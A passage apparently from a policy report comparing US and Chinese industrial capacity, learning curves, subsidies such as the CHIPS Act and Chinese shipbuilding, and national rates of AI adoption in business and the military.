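Rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, are the clearest case. China mines about 60% of the world's supply and processes more than 90%. From the 1990s it accepted pollution and low profits, and its low prices drove American producers out. It gained magnet technology through a Chinese takeover of Magnequench, once part of General Motors. Low prices were not the only reason for China's success, since Chinese companies and researchers filed about 26,000 rare earth patents between 1950 and 2018, compared with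 about 10,000 from American companies. In October 2025 Beijing announced export restrictions on rare earths and magnets that applied even to some trade between other countries.

The history of machine tools, which cut and shape the metal parts of other machines, shows that a country can lose an industrial lead within a decade or two if it stops investing. The United States led the world until the early 1980s. Then a recession hit, manufacturers looked for the cheapest equipment, and long relationships between toolmakers and their customers broke up, which led to a loss of tacit knowledge. This fits well with Sullivan's view that know-how follows factories.

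Rebuilding is slow. Girishankar reports that an American mine takes about 29 years to go from discovery to operation and that data centres wait three to five years in queues. China can take a giant battery factory from ground-breaking to production in under two years, though building this fast sometimes brings pollution or projects that nobody needs.

### The learning curve

Economists describe improvement through use with a learning curve. Each time a producer's cumulative output (everything it has ever made) doubles, the cost of making one more unit falls by a fixed share, called the learning rate. If the learning rate is *L*, one doubling leaves a cost of (1 − *L*) times the original, and *k* doublings leave (1 − *L*)^*k*. Growing from *N*₀ units to *N* takes log₂(*N*/*N*₀) doublings, so:

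cost at *N* = cost at *N*₀ × (1 − *L*)^log₂(*N*/*N*₀)

Suppose a robot costs $50,000 to make when the company has made 10,000 of them, and the learning rate is 20%.

| Cumulative output | Cost of one more robot | Robots needed for the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $50,000 | – |
| 20,000 | $40,000 | 10,000 |
| 40,000 | $32,000 | 20,000 |
| 80,000 | $25,600 | 40,000 |
| 160,000 | $20,480 | 80,000 |

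A company that has made 80,000 robots has costs 36% below those of a competitor that has made 20,000. It can charge less, win more orders and gain more experience. But its cost advantage shrinks if the competitor matches its new production. If each company makes another 20,000 robots a year, their totals after three years are 140,000 and 80,000, and the advantage falls to about 16%. To keep its advantage, the leader has to keep making several times as many robots as its competitor.

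Learning is also faster for new products, because early doublings take fewer units. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, reports in *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) that the number of robots in Chinese factories doubled from 1 million to 2 million between 2021 and 2024. Even at the record pace of 2025, adding the next 2 million would take nearly six years. Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage. According to OODA Loop's *China dominates global humanoid robot market with over 80% of installations*, customers installed only 16,000 worldwide in 2025, and the research firm Counterpoint expected the market to pass 100,000 by 2027. A country that wants an advantage from experience has more to gain in humanoids than in ordinary factory robots.

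### Who keeps the experience

Learning by doing gives a country an advantage only if the experience stays there. Irwin and Klenow (1994) tested this in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* with seven generations of memory chips that 32 companies sold between 1974 and 1992. Early in a generation's production, as much as 90% of output could be faulty, and later this could fall below 10%. At the same processing cost per wafer, raising the share of good chips from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each good chip by a factor of nine.

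The companies kept their costs secret, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from market prices and each company's share of sales. They then measured a company's experience as

own output + α × other domestic companies' output + γ × foreign companies' output

where output is cumulative. If α and γ were both zero, companies would learn only from their own work. If α were 1 and γ were 0, they would learn equally from every company in their own country and nothing from foreigners, which is what a national advantage would need.

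The learning rate averaged 20%, and α and γ were both about 0.3. A company learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from another company making one, whether or not the other company was foreign. Japanese companies learned no faster than American ones, though many Americans at the time thought they did. Irwin and Klenow concluded that a government that subsidises its own chipmakers also helps foreign ones.

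These spillovers can shrink an advantage a lot. Suppose Chinese companies have made 12,800 humanoid robots and companies elsewhere have made 3,200, roughly the split between installations in China and elsewhere in 2025. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each side is a single company.

- Without spillovers, China has four times the experience. That is two doublings, so its costs are 36% lower.
- With spillovers of 0.3, China has 12,800 + 0.3 × 3,200 = 13,760 units of experience and the others have 3,200 + 0.3 × 12,800 = 7,040. China has slightly less than twice as much, and its costs are only 19% lower.

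The real learning rate for humanoids could be quite different. For memory chips, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* found weaker learning after accounting for companies making several products at once. Learning was still strongest early in a chip's life.

Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation of chips lowered the cost of the next in only two of the seven generations, and then only slightly. This is evidence against the idea that a brief subsidy can capture an industry permanently. Japanese companies dominated memory chips in the 1980s but later lost the market to South Korea.

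Spillovers may be easier to block now. In more recent work on chip subsidies, Goldberg, Juhász and several other economists also found large spillovers across borders, but concluded that they result from deliberate choices. Chipmakers learn from their customers and suppliers, which can refuse to work with factories in a particular country. Export controls force many of them to refuse Chinese factories, so China probably learns less from foreign chipmakers than Japan once did. China can likewise stop its companies from working with American magnet and battery makers.

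A company can also take its experience abroad. In the early 1980s, IBM's engineers regularly compared faults at their chip plants in Germany and Vermont, and a breakthrough at one plant soon reached the other. A country that has fallen behind may catch up faster by attracting the most experienced company than by starting again with a domestic one.

### The two countries compared

China leads the United States on most measures of physical capacity. The first two rows of the table come from Dan Wang's article in Freedom Frequency, the third from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), and the last two from Girishankar.

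| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity added since 2020 | Nearly 2,000 gigawatts | Roughly 200 gigawatts |
| Nuclear plants under construction | 39 | None |
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | 354,000 | Almost 38,500 |
| Share of world rare earth processing | Over 90% | Very small |
| High-end machine tools | Depends on imports | Lost its lead in the 1980s |

The tenfold gap in new generating capacity overstates China's advantage, because capacity is what a plant could produce at full power. 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026) reports official figures of 4,160 gigawatts at the end of October, about 410 more than a year earlier, with solar and wind making up three quarters of the increase. Over the first ten months of 2026, China's plants ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full power, which is a third of the time and 214 hours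 less than in the same period of 2025. That implies they generated roughly 9 to 10 trillion kilowatt-hours in those ten months, about twice the 4.4 trillion the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects from American power plants in the whole year.

American construction is speeding up too. EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) reports 53 gigawatts added in 2025 and 86 planned for 2026. Batteries, which store power without generating any, make up 28% of the planned total, and solar makes up 51%, or about 44 gigawatts. If the solar panels run at a quarter of full power on average, they will supply an average of about 11 gigawatts. The 5.9 million AI chips that Nvidia is making in 2026 would need about 12 gigawatts, assuming 2 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. Many of these chips will go abroad, but the comparison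 shows why American AI companies worry about power.

China leads in robots mainly because its factory workforce is so large. In June 2026 IFR put China at 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, behind the United States, which ranked eighth. South Korea had 1,066, according to figures IFR published in November. Total numbers matter more than density for learning, because robot makers gain experience from every robot they sell. Chinese makers sold 195,000 in their home market in 2025, five times as many as all suppliers combined sold in the United States.

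In *The Bitter Lessons*, Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, expects American robots to be smarter and safer but Chinese ones to have better motors, batteries and other parts. He thinks the United States is probably already behind in many important areas of robotics. He would make robots one of the top priorities for new industrial investment and data centres one of the lowest, because private companies will pay for data centres anyway. If he is right, China could lose the contest over models and still have an advantage in using AI for physical work.

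### How one shortage holds back the rest

A data centre needs chips, power, cooling and a building, and extra supply of one can't make up for a shortage of another. If a company has a million chips but electricity for 600,000, it can run only 600,000. The other 400,000 lose value while they sit idle. If a chip is useful for four years, a one-year delay in connecting the data centre to power wastes at least a quarter of the chip's life.

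The same shortages reach AI by different routes and at different speeds:

- **Electricity** limits new data centres within months, and it affects both training and everyday use.
- **Advanced chip factories** limit how many AI chips anyone can make. Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, so a blockade or an earthquake there could stop most of the world's supply.
- **Rare earths** go into the magnets in robots' motors. Existing models would keep running without new supplies, but robot makers would soon have to cut production.
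- **Machine tools** shape the precise parts in robots, turbines and chipmaking equipment. Factories can use their existing tools for years, so a shortage would first limit expansion.

Getting around one shortage can lead to another. A company that can't wait for a grid connection may build its own gas-fired power station. But Taylor and Reolfi (2026), in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, report that gas turbines are scarce and that large ones need heat-resistant blades much like those in jet engines. Only a few companies can make these blades.

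Power supply in the United States is tighter in some regions than in others. Larson (2026), in *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question*, reports that the body responsible for grid reliability identified no high-risk regions for summer 2026, although analysts called this a reprieve before demand from data centres arrives. But PJM, the grid operator for an area that includes the large cluster of data centres in northern Virginia, holds auctions to secure enough power plants in advance, and EconoTimes reports that its auction for 2028–29 fell 6.8 gigawatts short of what reliability requires.

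China, by contrast, has plenty of power but too few chips. At the same 2 kilowatts per chip, Huawei's 1.5 million AI chips of 2026 would need about 3 gigawatts, less than 1% of the capacity China added in the past year. If China gets more chips, it will be able to switch them on sooner than the United States could.

### The CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is the largest recent American attempt to rebuild an industry. It provided $39 billion for chip factories and a tax credit worth 25% of what companies invest in them. Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025.

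TSMC's site in Arizona has produced the best results so far. The company won a grant of $6.6 billion, began volume production of 4-nanometre-class chips there in late 2024, and raised its planned American investment to $165 billion in March 2025. An executive reported that the share of working chips was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. That suggests TSMC transferred its experience across the Pacific, as IBM once did across the Atlantic. By October 2025 the factory was making dies for Nvidia's leading AI chips, although TSMC still sent them to Taiwan for packaging.

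It is uncertain how much of this the Act caused. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, two years before Congress passed the law, and later had other reasons to expand, including the boom in AI and the threat of tariffs. But it originally planned a single $12 billion factory, and a credit for a quarter or more of the cost must have made the expansion easier to justify.

Intel, the largest American chipmaker, did worse. It won the biggest grant, nearly $7.9 billion, but has delayed opening its Ohio site from 2025 to 2030 or later. Its main difficulty was finding outside customers, and a construction grant does little to solve that.

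### Government stakes in companies

In August 2025 the Trump administration converted most of the support it had not yet paid Intel into shares, taking about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion. The government paid $20.47 a share, and the price was above $35 by the end of the year. Taxpayers made a good profit on paper, but a higher share price doesn't increase chip production. The original grant paid Intel as it reached construction and production milestones, but the new agreement dropped most of those conditions. The government now also has a financial reason to favour Intel over TSMC's and Samsung's American factories.

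The deal with MP Materials, which owns the main American rare earth mine, more directly addresses the Chinese price cuts that bankrupted earlier American producers. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of the company's shares and guaranteed a price of $110 per kilogram for its main magnet metals for ten years. If the market price is $60, the government pays the other $50. Chinese companies therefore can't bankrupt MP Materials by cutting their prices, but every cut would cost the American government money.

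### SEMATECH and the contest with Japan

The United States had tried to rescue its chip industry before. In the mid-1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in world chip sales, and in 1987 fourteen American chipmakers set up a research consortium called SEMATECH, with about $100 million a year from the government. Its members first planned to work together on new ways of making chips, but soon focused on helping the companies that supplied manufacturing equipment. By 1993 American chipmakers were ahead again, and SEMATECH got much of the credit.

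It may not have deserved the credit for the American recovery. The yen had risen sharply, which made Japanese chips more expensive abroad, and a 1986 trade agreement had put pressure on Japan to stop selling chips below cost. South Korean companies took over much of the memory market, which Intel had left to concentrate on processors for personal computers. The recovery came largely from this kind of move to a more valuable product.

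Irwin and Klenow (1996) compared the research spending of SEMATECH's members with that of other American chipmakers, after accounting for factors such as exchange rates. They estimated that the consortium reduced its members' total research spending by about $300 million a year, probably because companies stopped repeating one another's work. This saving weakens the case for a subsidy, since companies that save money by cooperating have reason to fund the cooperation themselves. SEMATECH's members did so after federal funding ended in 1996.

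### Chinese shipyards

China's own programmes are a useful test of how much heavy subsidies can achieve. In 2000 China built less than 10% of the world's ships, and within a decade it was the largest producer. *Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) examines how much of that growth was due to government support. Most of the subsidies were hidden, so the paper estimates them from how Chinese shipyards' costs changed when the policy began, then simulates the industry with and without each kind of support.

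| Subsidy | Billion yuan | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 431 | Cheap land and other help for new shipyards |
| Production | 156 | Cheap steel, export credit and loans to buyers |
| Investment | 37 | Cheap loans and tax relief for expansion |

China's shipbuilding subsidies came to 624 billion yuan, or $91 billion. They raised its share of the world market by more than 40%, mostly at the expense of Japan and South Korea. But each yuan of subsidy added only 0.18 yuan to Chinese shipyards' lifetime profits. Most of the money went on attracting new companies, many of them small and inefficient, and some of their yards stood idle when orders collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis. Barwick and colleagues found no sign that shipyards learned from one another's experience, so spillovers, the usual argument for such subsidies, can't justify the cost.

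A government that wants power more than profit might still call this a success. Production and investment subsidies raised the industry's revenue by about 1.5 yuan for each yuan spent. The larger fleet cut freight rates by 6% and increased China's trade by about $144 billion a year, and naval construction may have benefited too. Governments planning for rivalry with other states have to count these benefits, although a government can also use them to excuse almost any amount of waste.

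Who loses the business also matters. China won orders away from its competitors, Japan and South Korea. If American subsidies draw chip production away from Taiwan and South Korea, the United States will be taking business from partners whose help it needs against China.

### When industrial policy works

*The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (2023), a research review by the economists Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik, explains that older studies of industrial policy found discouraging results partly because governments often support industries already in trouble. Newer studies look for better comparisons and tend to find larger benefits. In South Korea, for example, the industries the government favoured in the 1970s kept growing faster than others after the support ended. These findings don't mean that every subsidy will work, and the successes researchers choose to study may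 not be typical.

Juhász, Lane and Rodrik think officials need to work closely enough with companies to learn what is holding them back, but stay independent enough to refuse them. Officials won't know the right policy at the start, so they have to set conditions, watch the results and adjust the policy. The shipbuilding study supports this view. Returns improved when Beijing stopped helping every newcomer and drew up a list of shipyards that met its standards, although the list favoured state-owned yards over some of the most efficient ones.

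By this standard, the milestones in the original CHIPS Act grants were good policy, and dropping them for Intel was a mistake. Even with milestones, Intel is hard to discipline because the government can't easily let such a large company fail. It is easier to stop paying one company when the government also supports its competitors, which the Act did by funding TSMC, Samsung and Micron.

The timing of subsidies can matter as much as which companies receive them. Barwick and colleagues found that subsidies in a slump would have been nearly twice as effective at raising long-term profits as subsidies in a boom, when expansion costs more and weaker companies can survive. In 2026, subsidised American chip and power projects are competing with record private construction for the same electricians and turbines. As with research, the government could get more for its money in a slump.

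### Tariffs and local resistance

Tariffs can give a new factory time to gain experience, but they also raise the price of what it buys. If half the cost of a $20 billion chip factory goes on imported machines, a 15% tariff on them would add $1.5 billion if the owner bore it all. That would cancel about a fifth of a 35% tax credit. Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce, economists at the Federal Reserve, found that the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 reduced American manufacturing employment overall, because more expensive inputs and foreign retaliation outweighed the protection. Girishankar recommends limiting imports from companies that sell below cost or force others to hand over technology, instead of taxing whole sectors. Cases against such companies are harder to prove, but these limits do less damage to American factories that need foreign parts.

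Many communities don't want a data centre nearby. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks these disputes, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. That is less than a tenth of what the largest American technology companies are spending in 2026, so local opposition has slowed the expansion but not stopped it.

The residents have good reason to object. A data centre can employ a few dozen people and use as much electricity as a city. In PJM's area, the price that power plants receive for promising to be available rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26, largely because of expected demand from data centres. Households pay part of that price. Faster permits alone could increase the opposition. Requiring data centres to pay for their own power plants and grid connections would address the complaint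 about bills, and AI companies can probably afford it.

### Relying on allies' factories

The United States doesn't have to make everything itself. Japan and Germany make excellent machine tools, South Korea makes most high-bandwidth memory, and the Netherlands makes the best lithography machines. Developing equivalents at home would take decades, and they might be worse. Goujon and colleagues argue that the United States can't match China's scale alone but that a coalition could, if its members also gave one another's companies a large enough market.

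Even a very broad coalition would currently install fewer industrial robots than China. China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, while all other countries together installed about 246,000, over 100,000 fewer than China. The coalition's strength is in skills that China has tried and failed to acquire for decades, and these matter more than one would guess from the number of robots.

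Allies can also be vulnerable or unreliable. Taiwan's factories are within reach of Chinese missiles, which is the best argument for paying TSMC to build in Arizona even if its chips cost more there. German toolmakers sell a lot to China and might not want to give that up, especially if the United States puts tariffs on their exports.

The case for building at home, or in a nearby ally such as Canada, is strongest for goods that now come from China, which include rare earths but not high-end machine tools. New mines and refineries will take years. In the meantime the government could buy a stockpile of magnet metals, which, unlike AI chips, will be just as useful in ten years.

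## What early adoption at home adds to a lead

A country with the best models and plenty of factories can still gain little from AI if few of its companies use it. The strategy's sixth premise is that early deployment builds strength at home and dependence abroad. The first half draws on an idea from economic history that a new technology most benefits the country that uses it most widely, which may not be the country that invented it.

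### Ding's theory of diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding studies the spread of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which almost every industry can use. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review for the IMF's magazine, explains that Ding attributes a country's rise to broad adoption across many industries. An older theory held that a country rises by dominating a few new industries, such as chemicals, and profiting from them until others catch up.

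Electricity shows why adoption takes so long. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners gained little by replacing the steam engine with an electric motor. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. Electricity supplied about half of factory power by 1920, and manufacturing productivity rose quickly in the following decade.

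Before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemicals and was a strong competitor in electrical equipment, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Because electricity's largest effects came later, Ding mainly credits machine tools and interchangeable parts for this, which spread faster in the United States. American colleges were training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could use them. He makes a similar argument about Japan, which dominated memory chips in the 1980s while American companies used computers in more industries.

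Applied to AI, the argument has five premises:

1. Over decades, a country's power depends mostly on how fast productivity grows across its whole economy.
2. A general-purpose technology raises productivity mainly in the many industries that use it, not in the one that makes it.
3. The gains take decades, because companies have to reorganise and workers have to learn.
4. Inventions cross borders more easily than the ability to use them, which depends on having many people with ordinary engineering skills.
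5. AI is a general-purpose technology.

If all five are true, the country that spreads AI fastest will gain the most power, even if another country has better models. Suppose one country's model raises productivity by 12% wherever companies use it, but they use it in only 20% of the economy. Its rival's model raises productivity by 10%, and companies use it in half the economy. Productivity across the whole economy rises by 2.4% in the first country and 5% in the second.

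The third premise is the least certain for AI. A factory had to be rebuilt around electric motors, but an office can start using a new model the day it comes out. If reorganising around AI also turns out to be quick, slow adopters could catch up in years, and adopting early would give a much smaller advantage. The historical evidence is also thin, covering only a few contests between countries that differed in many ways. The United States, for instance, had a much larger home market than Germany. Ding told the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025) that he was asking how technology contributed to Britain's rise if it was the driving force, and wasn't offering a complete explanation.

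### Uses that reward the best model

Wide use of AI helps little with a problem that only the best model can solve. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) cites Anthropic's Mythos, which found software flaws that the best human experts and other AI systems had missed. The paper warns that such models could widen the gap between countries overnight.

A country with a weaker model could compensate by running more copies of it, but only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it finds a way into a system on 1% of attempts, 300 independent attempts give it a 95% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.99^300). If the attack is beyond its ability, extra attempts don't help. That may have been true of Kimi K3 in the test on browser flaws, where it never took full control of the target.

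This kind of advantage may not last long. JPMorganChase expects China to develop comparable models, and AISI put Kimi K3.1 Pro only about four months behind on long simulated attacks. But a spy agency could break into many networks in four months and stay hidden afterwards.

Defence also depends on wide adoption. A laboratory may find a flaw in hospital software in an afternoon, but each hospital remains exposed until it installs the fix. A country with the best model but badly maintained computers could do others great damage and still be easy to attack.

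### How use feeds back into a lead

Adoption would add more to a lead if it also helped a country build the next model. It can help in several ways, but a country that starts late can skip some of the work.

| What early use produces | How it helps | What a latecomer can skip |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | It pays for chips and research | Little, unless investors or the state pay instead |
| Data from real tasks | It shows developers where models fail | Some of it, by distilling a stronger model or paying experts to write tasks |
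| Trained staff | They know what to delegate and how to check it | Tricks for handling weak models, but not the practice of checking |
| Reorganised companies | They get more output from the same model | Other companies' mistakes, but not the reorganisation itself |

Revenue is the clearest American advantage, since OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about ten times as much from models as Chinese companies do. But American adoption doesn't always pay for American research. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that a growing number of American companies use Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb, which relies on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

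Customer data is less useful to developers than one might expect, because many businesses refuse to let them train on confidential files. Factories and vehicles may be more valuable sources, since nobody can download a record of how a particular machine fails. Such data would suit China's focus on industrial uses. According to *Two Loops* (2026) by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, even the Chinese term "general AI" puts the emphasis on goals such as manufacturing productivity and on tailoring models to particular industries.

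Early adopters can also waste a lot of money. Suppose that in early 2023, when most models could handle only a few thousand words at a time, an insurance company built a system to read claims. Its engineers would have written software to cut each file into pieces, summarise them and combine the summaries. By the end of that year, several models could read a whole book at once, so a competitor that had waited could build its system without most of that software.

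The company might spend $3 million, including $2 million on software that the next model makes useless. If the system saved $1 million before then, the company would be $1 million worse off than if it had waited. The remaining $1 million of spending might have gone on digitising old records and collecting past claims with known answers to test the system. Those would still be useful with the new model, and the competitor would have to start on them from scratch. Early adoption is therefore safest when most of the money goes on records, tests and training that will work with any model.

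### Which country uses AI more

Pensalwar argues that American businesses are adopting AI more slowly than Chinese ones, but Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better at spreading key technologies. CSIS collected three surveys that covered both countries, and their results also conflict.

| Survey | What it counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
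| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents who use AI for work | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The first survey also found American organisations slightly ahead in fully implementing AI, so more Chinese organisations may have been experimenting. CSIS calculates from Microsoft's percentages that China had about 150 million working-age AI users and the United States 58 million. The percentage of people using AI is the better guide to productivity, while the total number of users matters more for data and revenue.

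China's official figure is much higher than Microsoft's. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) gives the state internet information centre's count for the first half of 2026. A few months of growth can't explain most of the difference. Microsoft bases its estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for each country, and may miss people who use only Chinese phone apps. The official count covers any user of generative AI, and the most common use, at 76%, was getting answers to questions.

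One widely quoted figure is evidence that Americans use AI less than Singaporeans do, but if anything it counts against the claim that China is ahead of the United States at putting AI to use. A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes that claim after citing Stanford's finding that the United States ranks 24th in the world, with 28.3% of people using AI, compared with 61% in Singapore. But the 28.3% appears to be a later estimate from Microsoft's series, in which China was well below the United States.

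Figures for businesses depend even more on the question asked. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that 78% of American firms in a survey of executives used AI in some way. In mid-2025, the US Census Bureau's regular survey asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and about 9% had. The figure nearly doubled when the bureau widened the question to any business function. Most American businesses are also small, and small firms use AI less.

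Surveys of AI use at work differ in whom they ask. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of American employees use AI at least weekly. *Chinese enterprises embrace AI to reshape workplace* (Xinhua, 2026) puts the figure for Chinese professionals at 97.5%, with nearly half using it daily. An online recruitment company helped conduct the Chinese survey, and its respondents are probably mostly office workers, while the American figure includes people who stock shelves and drive lorries. Xinhua also cites a KPMG survey in which 81% of Chinese companies had deployed AI agents in their technology departments, compared with 69% of companies worldwide. This is better evidence of a Chinese advantage because KPMG asked about the same kind of use everywhere, although the figures cover only one department.

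In August, RAND published a study of 1,181 Chinese and American companies that develop AI, which Zhou (2026) reproduces in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*. The study is often described as a survey, but it is a dataset that RAND compiled, and it doesn't measure adoption. About a fifth of the companies in each country build general models. The rest mostly sell products for particular tasks. The American ones are concentrated in software, health care, scientific research and cybersecurity, and the Chinese ones in robotics, self-driving vehicles, manufacturing, transport and energy. If customers buy these products, AI is probably entering factories faster in China and offices faster in the United States.

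### Wide use and small gains

Many people in the United States and China use AI, but few use it heavily. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls American use "widespread but shallow" because workers in many occupations use generative AI, but in most occupations fewer than half do. Citi's *AI Transition* (2026) describes chatbot use in China in almost the same words.

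AI's effects on business are small so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). The executives used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years, although they expected productivity to rise by 1.4% over the next three. In China, almost half of companies in a survey of 205 executives said returns on AI had fallen short of expectations, and many couldn't work out what the return was (Yicai Global, *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations*, 2026).

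These results fit Ding's third premise, since electric motors also did little for productivity while factories kept their old layout. They are also consistent with AI being less useful than its developers hope. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, before the most capable agents of 2026 came out, so repeating the survey would be a good test.

Neither country has a clear overall lead in adoption. China's government pushes companies to use AI through its AI Plus plan, but Chinese companies make relatively little use of cloud computing, which CSIS says makes it harder to deploy and upgrade AI on a large scale. The United States is stronger in cloud computing and has more chips to run models on. If Ding is right about skills, the US government could achieve more by training ordinary technicians and software engineers than by helping the companies that already use AI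 most.

### Public attitudes

Chinese people are much keener on AI than Americans are. Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) reports an Edelman survey in which 54% of people in China embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17% in the United States. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Only 16% of Americans expect AI to have a positive effect on society, according to a Pew poll reported by Gizmodo.

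Many Americans use AI despite their doubts. In the same poll, 38% of employed adults said they used it at work. Distrust can still slow adoption where people have a say, such as in schools or in planning decisions about data centres. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54%. More Americans worried that federal rules would not go far enough (41%) than that they would go too far (27%). A government that wants faster adoption may therefore gain more support by setting credible rules than by removing rules.

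### Who benefits from new weapons

Armed forces often struggle to use inventions they already own. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that who benefits from a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it.

| | Little organisational change | A lot of organisational change |
|---|---|---|
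| **Low cost** | Almost everyone adopts it, and nobody keeps an advantage for long | Newer and more flexible forces gain on established ones |
| **High cost** | Rich states benefit most | Few states manage it, and those that do can stay ahead for a long time |

Aircraft carriers were expensive and required navies to change a lot. Britain built the first ones, but its navy used them mainly to support battleships, while the American and Japanese navies learned to use them as their main striking force. Suicide bombing costs very little, but some long-established armed groups never adopted it because it didn't fit the way they worked.

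AI is hard to place in the table because training a frontier model is very expensive, but private companies pay for it, and an army can buy access or download an open-weight model cheaply. Using AI requires a large organisational change, because commanders have to decide which judgements to hand over and soldiers have to learn when to distrust its answers. That would put military AI closer to the top right of the table, where flexibility helps more than a large budget. Ukraine, which set up a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024, is an example of what a poorer country can do.

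### The Pentagon and the Chinese armed forces

The Pentagon's best-known AI programme, Project Maven, began in 2017 to analyse drone video. Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American army corps using Maven's software could do with about 20 people the targeting work that had taken roughly 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The corps achieved this through years of exercises in which soldiers and programmers changed the software and the procedures together, much as Horowitz's theory would predict.

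In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered the armed forces to adopt AI much faster. His strategy set up seven projects, including drone swarms and AI agents that help plan battles. It also expanded GenAI.mil, a service that offers commercial chatbots to about three million military and civilian staff, and called for giving them new commercial models within 30 days of public release. This deadline could keep a lead in frontier models from going unused, but it leaves very little time to find out how a model fails in combat.

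The Pentagon faces bigger obstacles to adopting AI than money. In 2023 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and had not defined who belonged to its AI workforce, so it couldn't know how many more specialists it needed. The Pentagon also relies on private companies, and even an American company may not let the armed forces use its frontier model as they like. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

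China's armed forces have problems of their own. Another 2024 Georgetown study reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts, who worried about poor data, weak testing and whether commanders could trust AI. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data for training or testing systems. China may find it easier than the Pentagon to make companies cooperate, but orders alone can't teach officers to point out a system's mistakes.

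### Speed and failure

Adopting AI quickly is worthwhile only if it works well enough. Suppose AI saves an office ten minutes on each case, but each mistake takes 20 hours to fix. At a 1% error rate, the office saves 1,000 minutes over 100 cases but spends 1,200 fixing the one mistake. At half that error rate, it saves a net 400 minutes per 100 cases on average. Waiting a few months for a more reliable model could therefore turn a net loss of time into a saving.

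In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries, which could identify and engage targets largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three airmen. A later Pentagon review found that the crews' training had taught them to trust the software too much. Hegseth still cut the office that independently tests new weapons to 46 people in May 2025, about half its previous size, even though faster adoption gives such an office more to do.

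The risk of misuse depends on which abilities spread. An accounting assistant is little help to a terrorist, but a model that finds software flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations, many of them responsible for important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Delaying wider release helps less in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than fixing a program. Developers could limit the most dangerous biological abilities to researchers whose identity and work they have checked, and let everyone else use the rest of the model.

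A serious failure could also slow adoption for years. For about three decades after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American utilities did not start any reactor that they went on to complete. The accident was only part of the cause, since high costs had already led utilities to cancel many orders. But nuclear power had more public support before the accident than AI has now, which is a good reason to begin adopting AI for work that people can easily check.

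## Whether early deployment abroad keeps customers

According to the second half of the sixth premise, early deployment creates dependence abroad because foreign users who build on American AI will find it hard to switch. American companies could then keep much of their revenue and influence even if Chinese systems became just as good. How well this works depends on what the customer bought, since the time needed to replace part of an AI system ranges from a day to several years.

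### How markets and customers lock in

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed that a market can settle on one of two competing technologies because of small early events, even if the other would have been better in the long run. He worked out the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and gave his best-known account of it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

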